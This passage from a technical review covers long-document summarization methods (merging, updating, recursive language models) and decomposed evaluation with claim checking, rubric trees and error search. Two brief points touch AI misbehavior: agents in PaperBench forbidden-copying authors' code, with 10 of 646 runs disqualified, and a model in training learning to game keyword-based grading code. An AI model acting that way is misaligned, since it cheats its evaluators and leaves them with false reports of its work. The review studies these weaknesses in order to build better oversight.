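Chang and colleagues did not test faithfulness, which is whether the source text supports a summary's claims. The annotators worked without the books, so a summary that read smoothly but attributed an action to the wrong character would have passed. The researchers did look at some summaries of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. Claude 2 named the wrong woman as one character's mother, and GPT-4 got his parentage right in one place and wrong in another.

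GPT-4 then checked summaries from more settings for the same eight types of error, sentence by sentence. Human checkers agreed with 78 percent of its marks, compared with 80 percent of the annotators' marks. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, 79 percent of the sentences in Claude 2's updated summaries were free of errors, compared with 91 percent in its merged summaries. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, the figures were about 91 percent for updating and 90 percent for merging. An average book has only three chunks of that size, so the updating model revises its summary twice instead of more than 90 times.

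The number of revisions affects facts as well as style. If each revision keeps a fact from the first chunk with a probability of 0.98, the fact has a 40 percent chance of surviving 45 revisions, about the same as surviving four steps up a tree at 0.8 each. With two revisions, its chance is 96 percent. Larger chunks mean fewer revisions, but the summary can still lose early material. Claude 2, reading 88,000 tokens at a time, left out the entire first generation of the family in *A History of Burning* and concentrated on the end of the book.

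Two years later, Miyazato, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *BookAsSumQA*, compared merging and updating again, using GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 30 books from the BookSum collection. They asked for summaries of up to 300 tokens about one aspect of a book, such as romance or crime, and then had a language model answer questions using only the summary. Merging did slightly better. With GPT-4o mini, answers based on the merged summaries scored 22.5 on ROUGE-1, compared with 21.9 for updating, and the gap with Llama was about the same. For general summaries, GPT-4o mini did equally well with both methods, and Llama did better with updating.

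This is weak evidence for merging. A limit of 300 tokens leaves little room for the extra detail that is updating's main strength. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions, nobody compared the scores with human judgments, and the books are old enough that the models could have memorized them. Some questions also fit their category badly, such as a "fantasy" question for *Vanity Fair* about the friendship between two soldiers. A sample summary made by merging places Rebecca's affair with Lord Steyne after her husband's death, although in the novel her husband catches them together.

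Miyazato and colleagues also tried searching each book for relevant passages and summarizing only those. This did worse than merging for short books, but about as well for books longer than 200,000 words.

Training might make updating work better. *MaxIM* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to update summaries and tested on 338 scientific papers. By the later parts of a paper, the running summary is full, so the model can add a new claim only by removing something else. The trained model learned to drop background material, and its summaries included 26.8 percent of the claims from chunks 21 to 25. A simpler version, which had taken in more than half the claims at the start, included 23.3 percent of these later ones. The small gain is more of a concern than the low percentages, since a short summary has to omit most claims anyway. Another concern is that papers, unlike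 most novels, announce their main results in advance.

### Returning to the source

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers check the book when judging higher-level summaries. Ou and Lapata gave the model that writes the summaries similar access to the original text by passing short passages from it up the tree, either along with the summaries or instead of them.

They tried three ways of choosing the passages:

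- Extract: a separate model, trained to pick out important sentences, selects up to 20 from each chunk.
- Retrieve: a program cuts the chunk into passages of about 100 tokens and uses the chunk's summary as a search query to find the closest matches.
- Cite: the summarizing model cites numbered passages as it writes, and the program keeps the ones it cited most often.

Each can then work in two ways, which makes six variants. With "replace", the program discards the summaries, and the model writes the next summary from the passages alone. With "support", the model gets the summaries and uses the passages as evidence. Ou and Lapata tested the variants on 151 sets of US federal court documents, averaging 156,000 tokens, and 194 books published after 2022, averaging 133,000. Both collections came with summaries by experts. The summarizing models were Llama 3.1 8B and a compressed version of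 Llama 3.1 70B, reading chunks of 8,000 tokens.

The results depend heavily on the measure. AlignScore estimates how well the source text supports a summary. PRISMA splits the model's summary and the expert's summary into single facts, and has GPT-4o mini check which facts in each one the other supports. If P is the share of the model's facts that the expert's summary supports, and R is the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary supports, the score is

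PRISMA = 2PR / (P + R).

The table shows both scores for the 70B model, out of 100.

| Method | Court documents, AlignScore | Court documents, PRISMA | Books, AlignScore | Books, PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, cut off at 128,000 tokens | 77.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary merging | 76.3 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Extract, replace | 79.9 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Extract, support | 79.0 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
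| Retrieve, replace | 80.3 | 43.8 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
| Retrieve, support | 78.8 | 49.8 | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Cite, replace | 85.8 | 40.6 | 78.4 | 21.8 |
| Cite, support | 83.9 | 46.8 | 57.0 | 40.8 |

On the books, "cite, replace" has by far the best AlignScore and the worst PRISMA score. The other measures show the same split. Like AlignScore, SummaC compares a summary with its source, and it scored replacement higher on both sets of texts. ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare a summary with the expert summaries, scored support higher.

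Replacement scores well against the source because the model works from the source's own sentences and its summary tends to stay close to them. AlignScore and SummaC check whether the text supports the summary, but not whether the summary contains what matters, so an accurate summary of a novel's small talk would score very well. When Ou and Lapata read the summaries made by replacement, they found that the model often dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. A 100-token passage from a novel may describe only one moment, while a summary of the same length covers several events, so replacement gives the model less of the story to work with.

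Merging more text at once helped a little. When the 8B model could merge up to 32,000 tokens of passages at a time instead of 8,000, the PRISMA score of "retrieve, replace" on books rose from 23.3 to 27.9, but "retrieve, support" scored 38.4 with only 8,000.

To find out which measures to trust, the researchers checked summaries of one romance novel claim by claim. The book supported 73 percent of the claims from "extract, support", 59 percent from ordinary merging and 49 percent from "extract, replace". AlignScore had ranked "extract, replace" highest across all the books, so it is a poor guide here even to faithfulness, which it is supposed to measure. But the check is tiny. The percentages are consistent with 22 claims in each of the first two summaries, so the improvement over ordinary merging would be only three claims.

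"Extract, support" is probably a real improvement on ordinary merging, since it also gained 3.4 points on PRISMA over 194 books, but it can't do everything a labeler with the book could. At each level, the program chooses from the passages it kept at the level below, so a sentence it skips at the leaf level never comes back. Retrieval has a further weakness, because a search based on a summary finds evidence about what the summary already contains. If the summary has Ruth burning the letters, the search will find the scene with the letters, where the text mostly uses "she", but it won't look for the locked drawer that the summary left out.

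### Letting the model choose the split

In the mystery with the left-handed murderer, none of the systems so far can reach the last chapters and then go back to look for left-handed guests. To do that, the model would have to decide what to look up and where. Wu and colleagues described a similar general procedure in 2021 but replaced it with a fixed program.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, December 2025) introduced a system of this kind. A program stores the text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the main model's context window, and gives the main model only basic information, such as the text's length and first few words. The main model then writes code to look at parts of the text, search it or cut it up. The code can also call a language model on any piece and store the answer in another variable. After each step, the main model gets a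 shortened version of what its code printed and writes more code, until it marks something as the final answer.

For the mystery, the code might look like this:

```
chapters = book.split("CHAPTER")
notes = []
for chapter in chapters:
    notes.append(ask("List the guests and any physical details.", chapter))
answer = ask("Which guests are left-handed?", join(notes))
```

If the notes don't mention anyone's hands, the model can run the loop again with a better question, because it still has access to the book. A member of the 2021 project had hoped for this kind of split.

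Recursion depth is the number of layers of calls the system allows. At depth 0 the model can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths those models get their own Python sessions. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the calls. The table gives the scores out of 100. "Repeated summarizing" is an agent that condenses what it has read whenever its context window fills up, much like incremental updating.

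| Task | Input (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | Repeated summarizing | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code base | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 | 58 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 70.5 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 |
| Classify the entries in a list and combine the results | 131,000 | 44 | 46 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
| Find all pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 76 |

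GPT-5 scored 0 on the second task because the documents didn't fit in its 272,000-token context window. Repeated summarizing was also at a disadvantage, because the much weaker GPT-5 nano did the condensing. Even so, the method's failure on pairs is unsurprising, since a summary has to discard most entries before the model has identified which ones belong together.

The depth 0 column is the most relevant to decomposition. On the first two tasks, nearly all the improvement comes from keeping the text outside the context window and searching it with code. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94 on the document questions when it could read the text from a file, slightly better than any of the recursive versions. Calls to other models helped a lot on the last two tasks, where almost every line affects the answer and a keyword search can't determine a line's meaning. Summarizing a novel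 probably falls somewhere between these two kinds of task.

The recursive system's average cost was often similar to that of ordinary calls, but its cost varied a lot between runs. On the classification task, GPT-5 alone cost $0.14 per question, while the recursive system cost $0.43 at depth 1 and $1.10 at depth 2, where the standard deviation was $3.25. The median recursive run cost less than the median ordinary call, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average.

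Other models had more trouble. Qwen3-Coder, a large open-weight model, scored 36 on the classification task by itself, 48 at depth 1 and 26 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues blame the drop at depth 2 on errors in its code, which multiply when each call can also write code. It also made thousands of calls for basic tasks until they added a warning to its instructions. Models sometimes submitted their plan as the final answer. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, badly formatted answers and very rapid growth in running time and token use.

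Short inputs are a weak point as well. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the method often did worse than the model alone below 131,000 tokens, a range that would include many novels. But Zhang and colleagues found that it beat GPT-5 at every length they tried above about 16,000 tokens. Zhang's team chose tasks that need either a single fact or nearly every line of the input, while the 2026 paper used a broader set of questions. The advantage seems to depend more on the kind of task than on length.

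### Can a model learn to decompose?

Current models can split tasks usefully without special training, but not as well as a person with some idea of the task's structure. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made up of connected subproblems. It solved 39 percent alone, 51 percent as a recursive model, and 66 percent when the researchers added hints about how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, its score fell from 26 percent to 6 when it chose its own splits, then rose to 32 with the hints. On the classification task, the first split the model tried also strongly affected the result.

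Training helps. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the main model's steps in about 1,000 successful runs by Qwen3-Coder, a much larger model. They did not train it to handle the calls, reasoning that any decent language model can already answer a question about a short text. The small model's scores on the four tasks improved by a median of 28 percent, although the training runs came from unrelated tasks. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce particular passages in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. It also improved on a harder version with texts of up to a million tokens. This resembles the 2021 result in which training on the first subtree carried over to whole books.

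Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, look into why training might carry over. Their recursive model writes no code. When it reaches a subproblem, it starts a fresh context containing only that subproblem, and passes back only the answer. They compared it with a standard model that keeps all its work in one growing text. Both were small, six-layer networks that learned from the same worked solutions to problems such as

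add(square(double(2)), 1)

with only the last digit of each result kept. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The recursive model works out double(2) without the rest of the expression in view.

When the worked solutions were no longer than those in training, both models were almost perfect. When they were 25 to 50 percent longer, the recursive model got 99 percent of the problems right and the standard model 25 percent. At more than five times the training length, the scores fell to 76 and 10 percent. Yang and colleagues argue that the standard model learns shortcuts. In training, for example, a number from an earlier step may often happen to equal the final answer, so the model learns to copy it. The recursive model can't learn this shortcut because the number isn't in its context.

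They also prove that if a recursive model solved a subproblem correctly in training, it will solve it correctly inside any larger problem. The proof doesn't cover new subproblems, and it assumes that the right answer depends only on the subproblem's own text. That assumption holds for double(2), but not for a page on which a man proposes to a woman, because the right summary depends on the next page. Isolating subproblems protects the arithmetic model from misleading context, but a summarizer needs much of the context that isolation removes.

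A model can learn to choose splits that improve its results on tasks with known answers, which partly answers the 2021 question. Yang and colleagues' models were given the correct splits in their training examples, so their results are evidence more about using a split than about finding one. Zhang and colleagues selected their training runs by benchmark score, and none of their main tasks was summarizing a book, for which no such score exists. Wu and colleagues also wanted pieces that a person could judge, but a recursive model can score highly even if nobody can follow its split, and a run with thousands of calls would be very hard to follow.

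### Reading the whole book at once

A model that reads the whole novel at once loses no information at chunk boundaries. This removes what Xu and colleagues call task loss, but not the loss that occurs because the model handles long inputs less accurately.

In Ou and Lapata's direct comparison of summaries, ordinary merging beat whole-text reading on PRISMA by 7 points on books and by almost as much on court documents. But many of the whole-text summaries were written without the book's ending, because Llama 3.1 could read only 128,000 tokens and the average book had 133,000. Llama 3.1 is also from 2024, and models have become much better at handling long inputs since then.

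Newer comparisons use questions instead of summaries, and they mostly favor reading everything together, or find no difference:

- *ChunkRank* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on short documents. Splitting made almost no difference when one passage contained the answer. When the answer required facts from several places, the model scored 55 with the whole document and 35 with chunks. These documents averaged only about 1,300 tokens, and the researchers had split them into very small pieces on purpose.
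- *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 images of documents with 100 pages or more. It scored 0.204 with the whole document in one request and 0.193 with chunks. Both were less than half the score for shorter documents (0.444), so splitting didn't cure the trouble with length.
- Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-RAG*, used 102 questions about sets of financial reports or academic papers, each set with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0 when it read everything. A system that gave each document to a separate model scored 58.1, at 38 percent of the cost.

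The last comparison isn't quite fair to splitting, because the separate models were the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and could only search their documents, not read them through. All three comparisons also use questions about particular facts. A summary has to cover the whole text in proportion, and a model might answer such questions well but summarize poorly, or the reverse.

For novels, the best recent evidence comes from Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*. They had nine models with windows of more than 500,000 tokens, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarize 150 out-of-copyright novels. To measure how much space each part of the story got, they matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described, and did the same for the novels' Wikipedia plot summaries. Compared with the human-written ones on Wikipedia, the models' summaries gave too much space to the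 ends of the books, as Claude 2's had in 2023.

The measurement is somewhat noisy because a language model did the matching, with an F1 score of 80 out of 100 against human matches on four novels. Wikipedia's editors can also misjudge what matters in a story, and a mystery's ending may deserve extra space. But a consistent emphasis on the end, across a large set of novels, does look like a fault in the reading. GPT-5.4's summaries were longer than the human ones on average but vaguer, with only 7 names of people, places and the like per 100 words, against 9 in the human summaries.

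When Fu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the full text of *The Divine Comedy*, some of the model's summaries were incomplete, although it had not reached its output limit. The model tended to summarize books chapter by chapter, and the poem has 100 cantos.

Neither of these studies included summaries made by merging, so they don't show which method is better for a current model. A tree would probably divide the space more evenly across the book at first, since every chunk gets its own summary. Merging those summaries could still lose material from the middle of the book, which Hicke and colleagues' method of matching sentences to chapters could also measure.

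## Can a long output be judged by checking its parts?

No matter how a model summarizes a novel, someone has to check the summary against the book. To make this manageable, researchers have split the work by the claims an output makes, the criteria it should meet, and its passages.

### Checking one claim at a time

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write short biographies of 183 people, then broke each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes" becomes three facts, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. The last is false, since Curie won two. A judge giving the whole sentence one verdict would reject it, although two of its three facts are right. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported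 and unsupported facts.

A biography's score is the share of its facts that a chosen source supports:

f(y) = supported facts in y / all facts in y

A model's FActScore is its average score over the biographies it writes, excluding refusals. When people checked the facts against Wikipedia, InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5. This human checking cost $4 per biography. The team then had a language model look up relevant passages and judge each fact, and the resulting estimates of the scores had an error of less than 2 percent. An average can be that accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because false claims that the checker accepts offset true ones that it rejects.

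The formula counts every fact as equally important and assumes the source settles each one beyond debate. It also measures only precision, so a biography consisting only of "Marie Curie was a physicist" would score 100 percent. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they mostly contain plain, checkable statements, whereas summaries of novels contain many claims of other kinds.

### Readers check summaries of novels

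In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) kept the cost of judging down by recruiting 14 people who had already read novels from 2023 or 2024 for pleasure. They bought electronic copies of 26 of those books, averaging 121,000 tokens, and had five models summarize each one by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 then split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims, each worded to make sense alone. The researchers checked 100 of these claims and could trace every one to its summary.

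The readers had the text of the book open as they marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They gave their reasons, with quotations where they could, and also commented on each summary as a whole. The table gives percentages of claims, except for the last column, which shows how many summaries the readers criticized for leaving out something important.

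| Model | Tokens per chunk | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 52 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 85 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 65 |

Readers faulted at least one claim in 125 of the 130 summaries. Checking the five summaries of one book took a reader about 11 hours, and the whole project cost $5,200. Splitting the summaries into claims made the verdicts precise but saved little time, even for people who had already read the book.

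Checking a summary's claims could not reveal omissions, because a list of claims contains only what the summary says. The readers found the omissions only because they knew the books and could comment freely. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries left out key events. Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model, gave too much weight to the ending in at least a fifth of its summaries.

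Kim and colleagues then tried to replace the readers with a model. They used 723 claims about seven of the books, and the readers had marked 69 of those claims as unfaithful. A checker that labeled every claim faithful would have been right 90 percent of the time, so the team measured the F1 score for unfaithful claims, which is high only if a checker catches most of them and raises few false alarms.

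| Checker | Evidence it received | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by a search | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The readers' own quotations | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 0.58 |

If a checker's misses and false alarms are equally common, an F1 of 0.58 means it misses about four in ten false claims, and about four in ten of its alarms are false. These models were from early 2024, and newer ones probably do better. The difference between passages and whole books is harder to explain by the models' age. Half of the unfaithful claims took indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one summary said a character's father pressured him to join the family business, but in the novel the father bribes people to get him his dream job. Some true claims were just as hard to match to a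 passage. One reader said the only accurate citation for a claim about an author's style would be the whole book. Splitting a summary into claims doesn't narrow down where the evidence is, and the evidence for a single sentence can be spread over 400 pages.

### When splitting makes fact-checking worse

A claim with several parts is usually true only if all of them are, so every extra part gives the checker another chance to go wrong. Suppose a claim splits into four facts, and a checker judges each one correctly 95 percent of the time. If the claim is true, the checker approves all four facts with a probability of

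0.95⁴ = 0.81.

Suppose a claim is split into four facts, and a checker judges each one independently with 95 percent accuracy. If the checker must approve all four facts to accept the claim, it will wrongly reject 19 percent of true claims (1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19). If one fact is false, it will wrongly accept the claim 4 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.95³ = 0.04). A checker that judged the whole claim at once with the same accuracy would wrongly reject 5 percent of true claims and wrongly accept 5 percent of false ones. Splitting helps only if single facts are much easier to judge than the whole claim.

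Checking the parts of an output separately is not always more accurate than judging it whole. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested checking parts separately with GPT-4 and found almost no change in accuracy, at two to four times the cost. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared splitting an answer into claims with judging it whole, using four newer models as judges. Whole judgments were more accurate with every judge on ASQA, a set of questions with long answers, by 7 to 16 points. They were also more accurate on a set whose answers were long lists, by 2 to 7 points. On a third set, splitting did at least as well with every judge, mainly because it is a stricter test and so was better at recognizing unsupported answers.

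*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested splitting on real-world claims for which people had found separate evidence for each part. Splitting a claim helped when the checker had this matched evidence and judged the parts reliably. When the evidence was coarse or the verdicts on the parts were noisy, splitting made no difference or did harm. The poor results with retrieved passages from novels fit this pattern.

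Leaving a claim whole is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that models tended to accept a complicated claim after finding evidence for only part of it. Splitting can be quite accurate. For *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers about animal health, researchers found flaws in how a model had split 11 of 120 passages. Correcting those splits by hand changed the affected scores by only 0.07 on average.

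Splitting a claim into parts can lose meaning even when the split looks accurate. If a program splits "Ruth left because her father lied" into "Ruth left" and "Ruth's father lied", both parts may be true even if Ruth left for another reason. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covers for guaranteeing that a split preserves a claim's truth.

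### Listing what ought to be there

To catch an omission, a checker needs a list of what the output should contain. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, had GPT-4o make such lists for 16 recent novels. They cut each book into chunks of 4,000 tokens, and GPT-4o sorted the key facts of each chunk into a small tree. For the scene with the burned letters, it might look like this:

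- Root, the central theme: jealousy is driving two sisters apart.
  - Branch, a supporting idea: Clara destroys what their mother left behind.
    - Leaf, a detail: Clara burns the letters while Ruth watches from the stairs.

GPT-4o then removed anything that the chunk didn't support, that was speculative, or that didn't matter, which left about 22,000 key facts. Three experts checked a sample of these decisions and agreed with about 96 percent. Next, GPT-4o wrote 814 questions, each about one chunk. Eight models had to answer them with short summaries after receiving the whole book. Recall is measured separately at each level:

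recall at a level = key facts at that level that appear in the summary / all key facts at that level

The models did worst on the leaves of the tree. They also missed more when the chunk came from the middle of the book, and they did worse on questions about meaning than on questions about plot. GPT-4o graded the summaries against the tree and the chunk, so it did not need the rest of the novel. Its verdicts agreed with experts' more than 90 percent of the time.

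Deng and colleagues argue that people who judge from memory, as they say the FABLES readers did, can verify only surface-level claims. But those readers had the books open and quoted from them, which weakens the objection. They could also use connections across the whole book, which the trees leave out. Each tree covers one chunk, and even its root gives only the theme of a few pages, so no tree could connect the left-handed guest with the murderer. The tree-based test measures whether a model can find and report what is in a passage, but it is a much weaker measure of whether the model knows which passages matter to the book.

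### Rubric trees

The same idea works for outputs without a source text if the list contains requirements instead of facts. In a rubric tree, someone splits the criteria for a good output into progressively narrower ones, a judge gives a verdict on each leaf, and a program combines the verdicts into an overall score. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used such trees to grade AI agents that tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch.

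They wrote each tree with one of the paper's authors and kept splitting until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check any leaf in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 leaves, about 416 per paper. At 15 minutes per leaf, checking one attempt would take 104 hours. In practice, an expert needed tens of hours. As with the novels, splitting made each judgment manageable for a person, but the total work was still large.

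A leaf scores 1 or 0, and every node above it gets the weighted average of its children's scores. Here is an invented example with five leaves:

| Requirement | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Main experiment** | 3 | (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.5 |
| The code implements the method | 1 | 1 |
| The experiment runs | 1 | 1 |
| The results match the paper's | 2 | 0 |
| **Comparison with an older method** | 1 | (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 1 |
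| The code implements the older method | 1 | 1 |
| The results match the paper's | 1 | 1 |

The whole attempt scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.625. The leaf for the main results accounts for 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5 percent, of the total, so failing it lowers the score by 0.375.

Starace and colleagues wanted this partial credit because a score that rises with each working piece of code can show gradual progress. But an attempt that fails to reproduce the paper's main finding still gets more than 60 percent, which would surprise anyone who thought the score measured whether the replication succeeded.

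In the main experiments, o3-mini graded each leaf using the paper, the full rubric and the ten files that looked most relevant. It reached an F1 of 0.83 on attempts that people had graded by hand, and grading cost about $66 per attempt. Starace and colleagues say that it was less accurate than an expert and still needs testing on submissions designed to fool it.

The trees also couldn't detect copying, a problem Leike and colleagues had anticipated in 2018 with their example of a plagiarized novel. An agent could satisfy many leaves by copying the original authors' code, which the rules forbade. The team used a separate program to search the agents' logs for forbidden websites, and disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

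### Can a model write the criteria?

Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, which is too long for everyday training data. A model can write the criteria instead, but this can make judging less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a hard question. GPT-4o picked correctly 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric and 42.9 percent of the time with one it had written from the question alone.

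Their remedy, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, works as follows:

1. A model reads the task and eight sample answers, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, it is too broad to tell them apart, so the model splits it into narrower ones. "Explains the method" might become "says why the method applies here" and "states when it fails".
3. One filter removes any criterion that favors an answer by a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one by GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that overlap with existing ones.
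4. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench, this increased the average rubric from 7 criteria to about 20. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy as the judge on JudgeBench and on a larger set of human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
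| Written from the task and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Split and filtered, weights corrected for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Showing the model sample answers before it wrote anything accounted for 11.2 of the 17.7 points gained on JudgeBench. Splitting and filtering added 3.2 points, and the weights added 3.3. Splitting mattered more on human preferences, where a rubric written in one pass did worse than using no rubric.

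The samples also had to be good. Half came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all of them came from GPT-4o, the best score on JudgeBench fell from 73.3 to 62.3. That limits the method's use for scalable oversight, because a developer supervising its strongest model may have no stronger model to sample from. The filter has a similar weakness, since it requires knowing in advance which of two models gives better answers.

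The weights are meant to keep similar criteria from counting several times. Shen and colleagues prove that, if every criterion is at least slightly better than a guess and its errors are well behaved, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most e^(−Q/2). In the simplest case, m criteria have equal weights, each has an edge μ over guessing and noise with variance σ², and the noise in any two has a correlation of ρ. Then

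Q = mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

If the criteria err independently, ρ is 0 and 20 criteria make Q 20 times as large as one does. If ρ is 0.5, 20 criteria make Q only 1.9 times as large as one does, and adding more would never make it twice as large. Splitting one vague criterion into ten that err together therefore barely increases Q.

It is uncertain whether the correction for overlap helps in general. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria fixed and applied the same weighting. Accuracy fell by a point with one judge and rose by 0.3 points with another. Combining the verdicts in a tree instead of a flat list lowered accuracy slightly with both judges.

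Using a tree to write the criteria did show an advantage. According to one judge, the resulting rubrics covered 57 percent of the criteria that experts had written for the same tasks, compared with 52 percent for a flat list. Much of this gain came from making more attempts, since repeated flat lists averaged 56.8 percent. With a second judge, however, only the tree brought a gain.

### Rules for combining verdicts

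Averaging scores lets any strength make up for any weakness, which is wrong for a medical answer that is clear and complete but dangerous. Rubric writers often add a rule for such cases, but a model may apply the rule inconsistently when it is part of a long prompt.

Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, take these rules out of the judge's hands. Before seeing any answer, a model translates the written rubric into a graph. Some nodes are criteria for a model to judge. Others are fixed operations, which convert a verdict to another scale, combine several verdicts, or act as a gate that caps or vetoes a score. In the invented replication example, a gate could say that an attempt scores at most 0.4 if the main results don't match:

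score = min(0.625, 0.4) = 0.4

A program rejects graphs with loops or missing inputs, then runs the operations in order, so a person can later see which rule lowered a score. The program can't check whether the graph matches what the rubric's writer meant.

The gains in accuracy were modest. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the graphs matched reference scores on a five-point scale 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points more often than an earlier prompting method on all four datasets. They still matched exactly only 33 to 50 percent of the time. On a set of news summaries, where the gain was smallest, correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.44 to 0.39. Being able to trace a score may be a better reason to use the method than its accuracy.

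*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) goes further and turns the criteria into Python code. If a patient's question mentions a penicillin allergy, such a program can reward other antibiotics and deduct points if amoxicillin appears without a warning. Once written, the program needs no model, and it ran up to 192 times as fast as a model that judged each criterion. But a model in training could learn to include the words that the code checks for. One of the generated programs also listed a maximum of 20 points when its parts added up to 19.

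A tree also lets a judge check a branch such as "safety" first and skip all the leaves below it if it sees no problem. Qian and colleagues tested this shortcut by editing correct answers to violate particular criteria. When the violations fell in several branches, one judge identified exactly the violated criteria in 24 percent of cases if it checked every leaf, and in 16 percent if it worked down from the top. Working down, it could not recover a violation it had missed at the branch, just as a book summary built from chapter summaries cannot recover a detail they left out. The best result, 28 percent, came from checking every leaf while showing the judge which branch each leaf belonged to.

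### Searching for errors at every level

In a proof, one bad step can ruin everything, so it makes more sense to look for the worst error than to average over the steps. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system called OSVerify for this. It is meant for experts who have far more AI-written solutions than they can read. The search goes through the solution like this:

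```
search(part, depth):
    errors = find_errors(problem, whole solution, part)
    if depth < limit and part can be split:
        left, right = split part in two
        errors = errors + search(left, depth + 1)
                        + search(right, depth + 1)
    return errors

search(whole solution, 0)
```

With a depth limit of 3, the model chooses where to cut the solution and examines up to 15 parts: the whole, two halves, four quarters and eight eighths. Unlike the leaf tasks in the book project, each call includes the complete solution and directs the model to one part, so nothing is lost at the boundaries. When it examines the whole solution, the model can find faults in the overall argument that no single step contains.

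A thorough search for errors also turns up some that aren't there, so a validator checks each proposed error separately. It classifies the error several times as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution, and the share of "serious" verdicts is the error's score. The solution's score is the highest among its errors, and the system rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

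The validator's job is close to that of the user in Leike and colleagues' work, who judges a plan in light of a specific objection. This seems easier than judging the whole. On research-level problems, Nie and colleagues measured how reliably gpt-oss-120b scored bad cases above good ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging proposed errors.

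They then set each method's threshold so that it rejected at most 5 percent of the correct solutions, and counted how many wrong ones it caught. On a set of competition problems, having the model judge each solution many times and counting the votes caught 38 percent of the wrong solutions. OSVerify caught 70 percent, and 90 percent after reinforcement learning improved the validator. On the research-level problems, the figures were 36, 58 and 62 percent.

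The benefit to experts depends on how rare correct solutions are. If a share p of the solutions is correct, the number an expert has to read for each correct one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f)),

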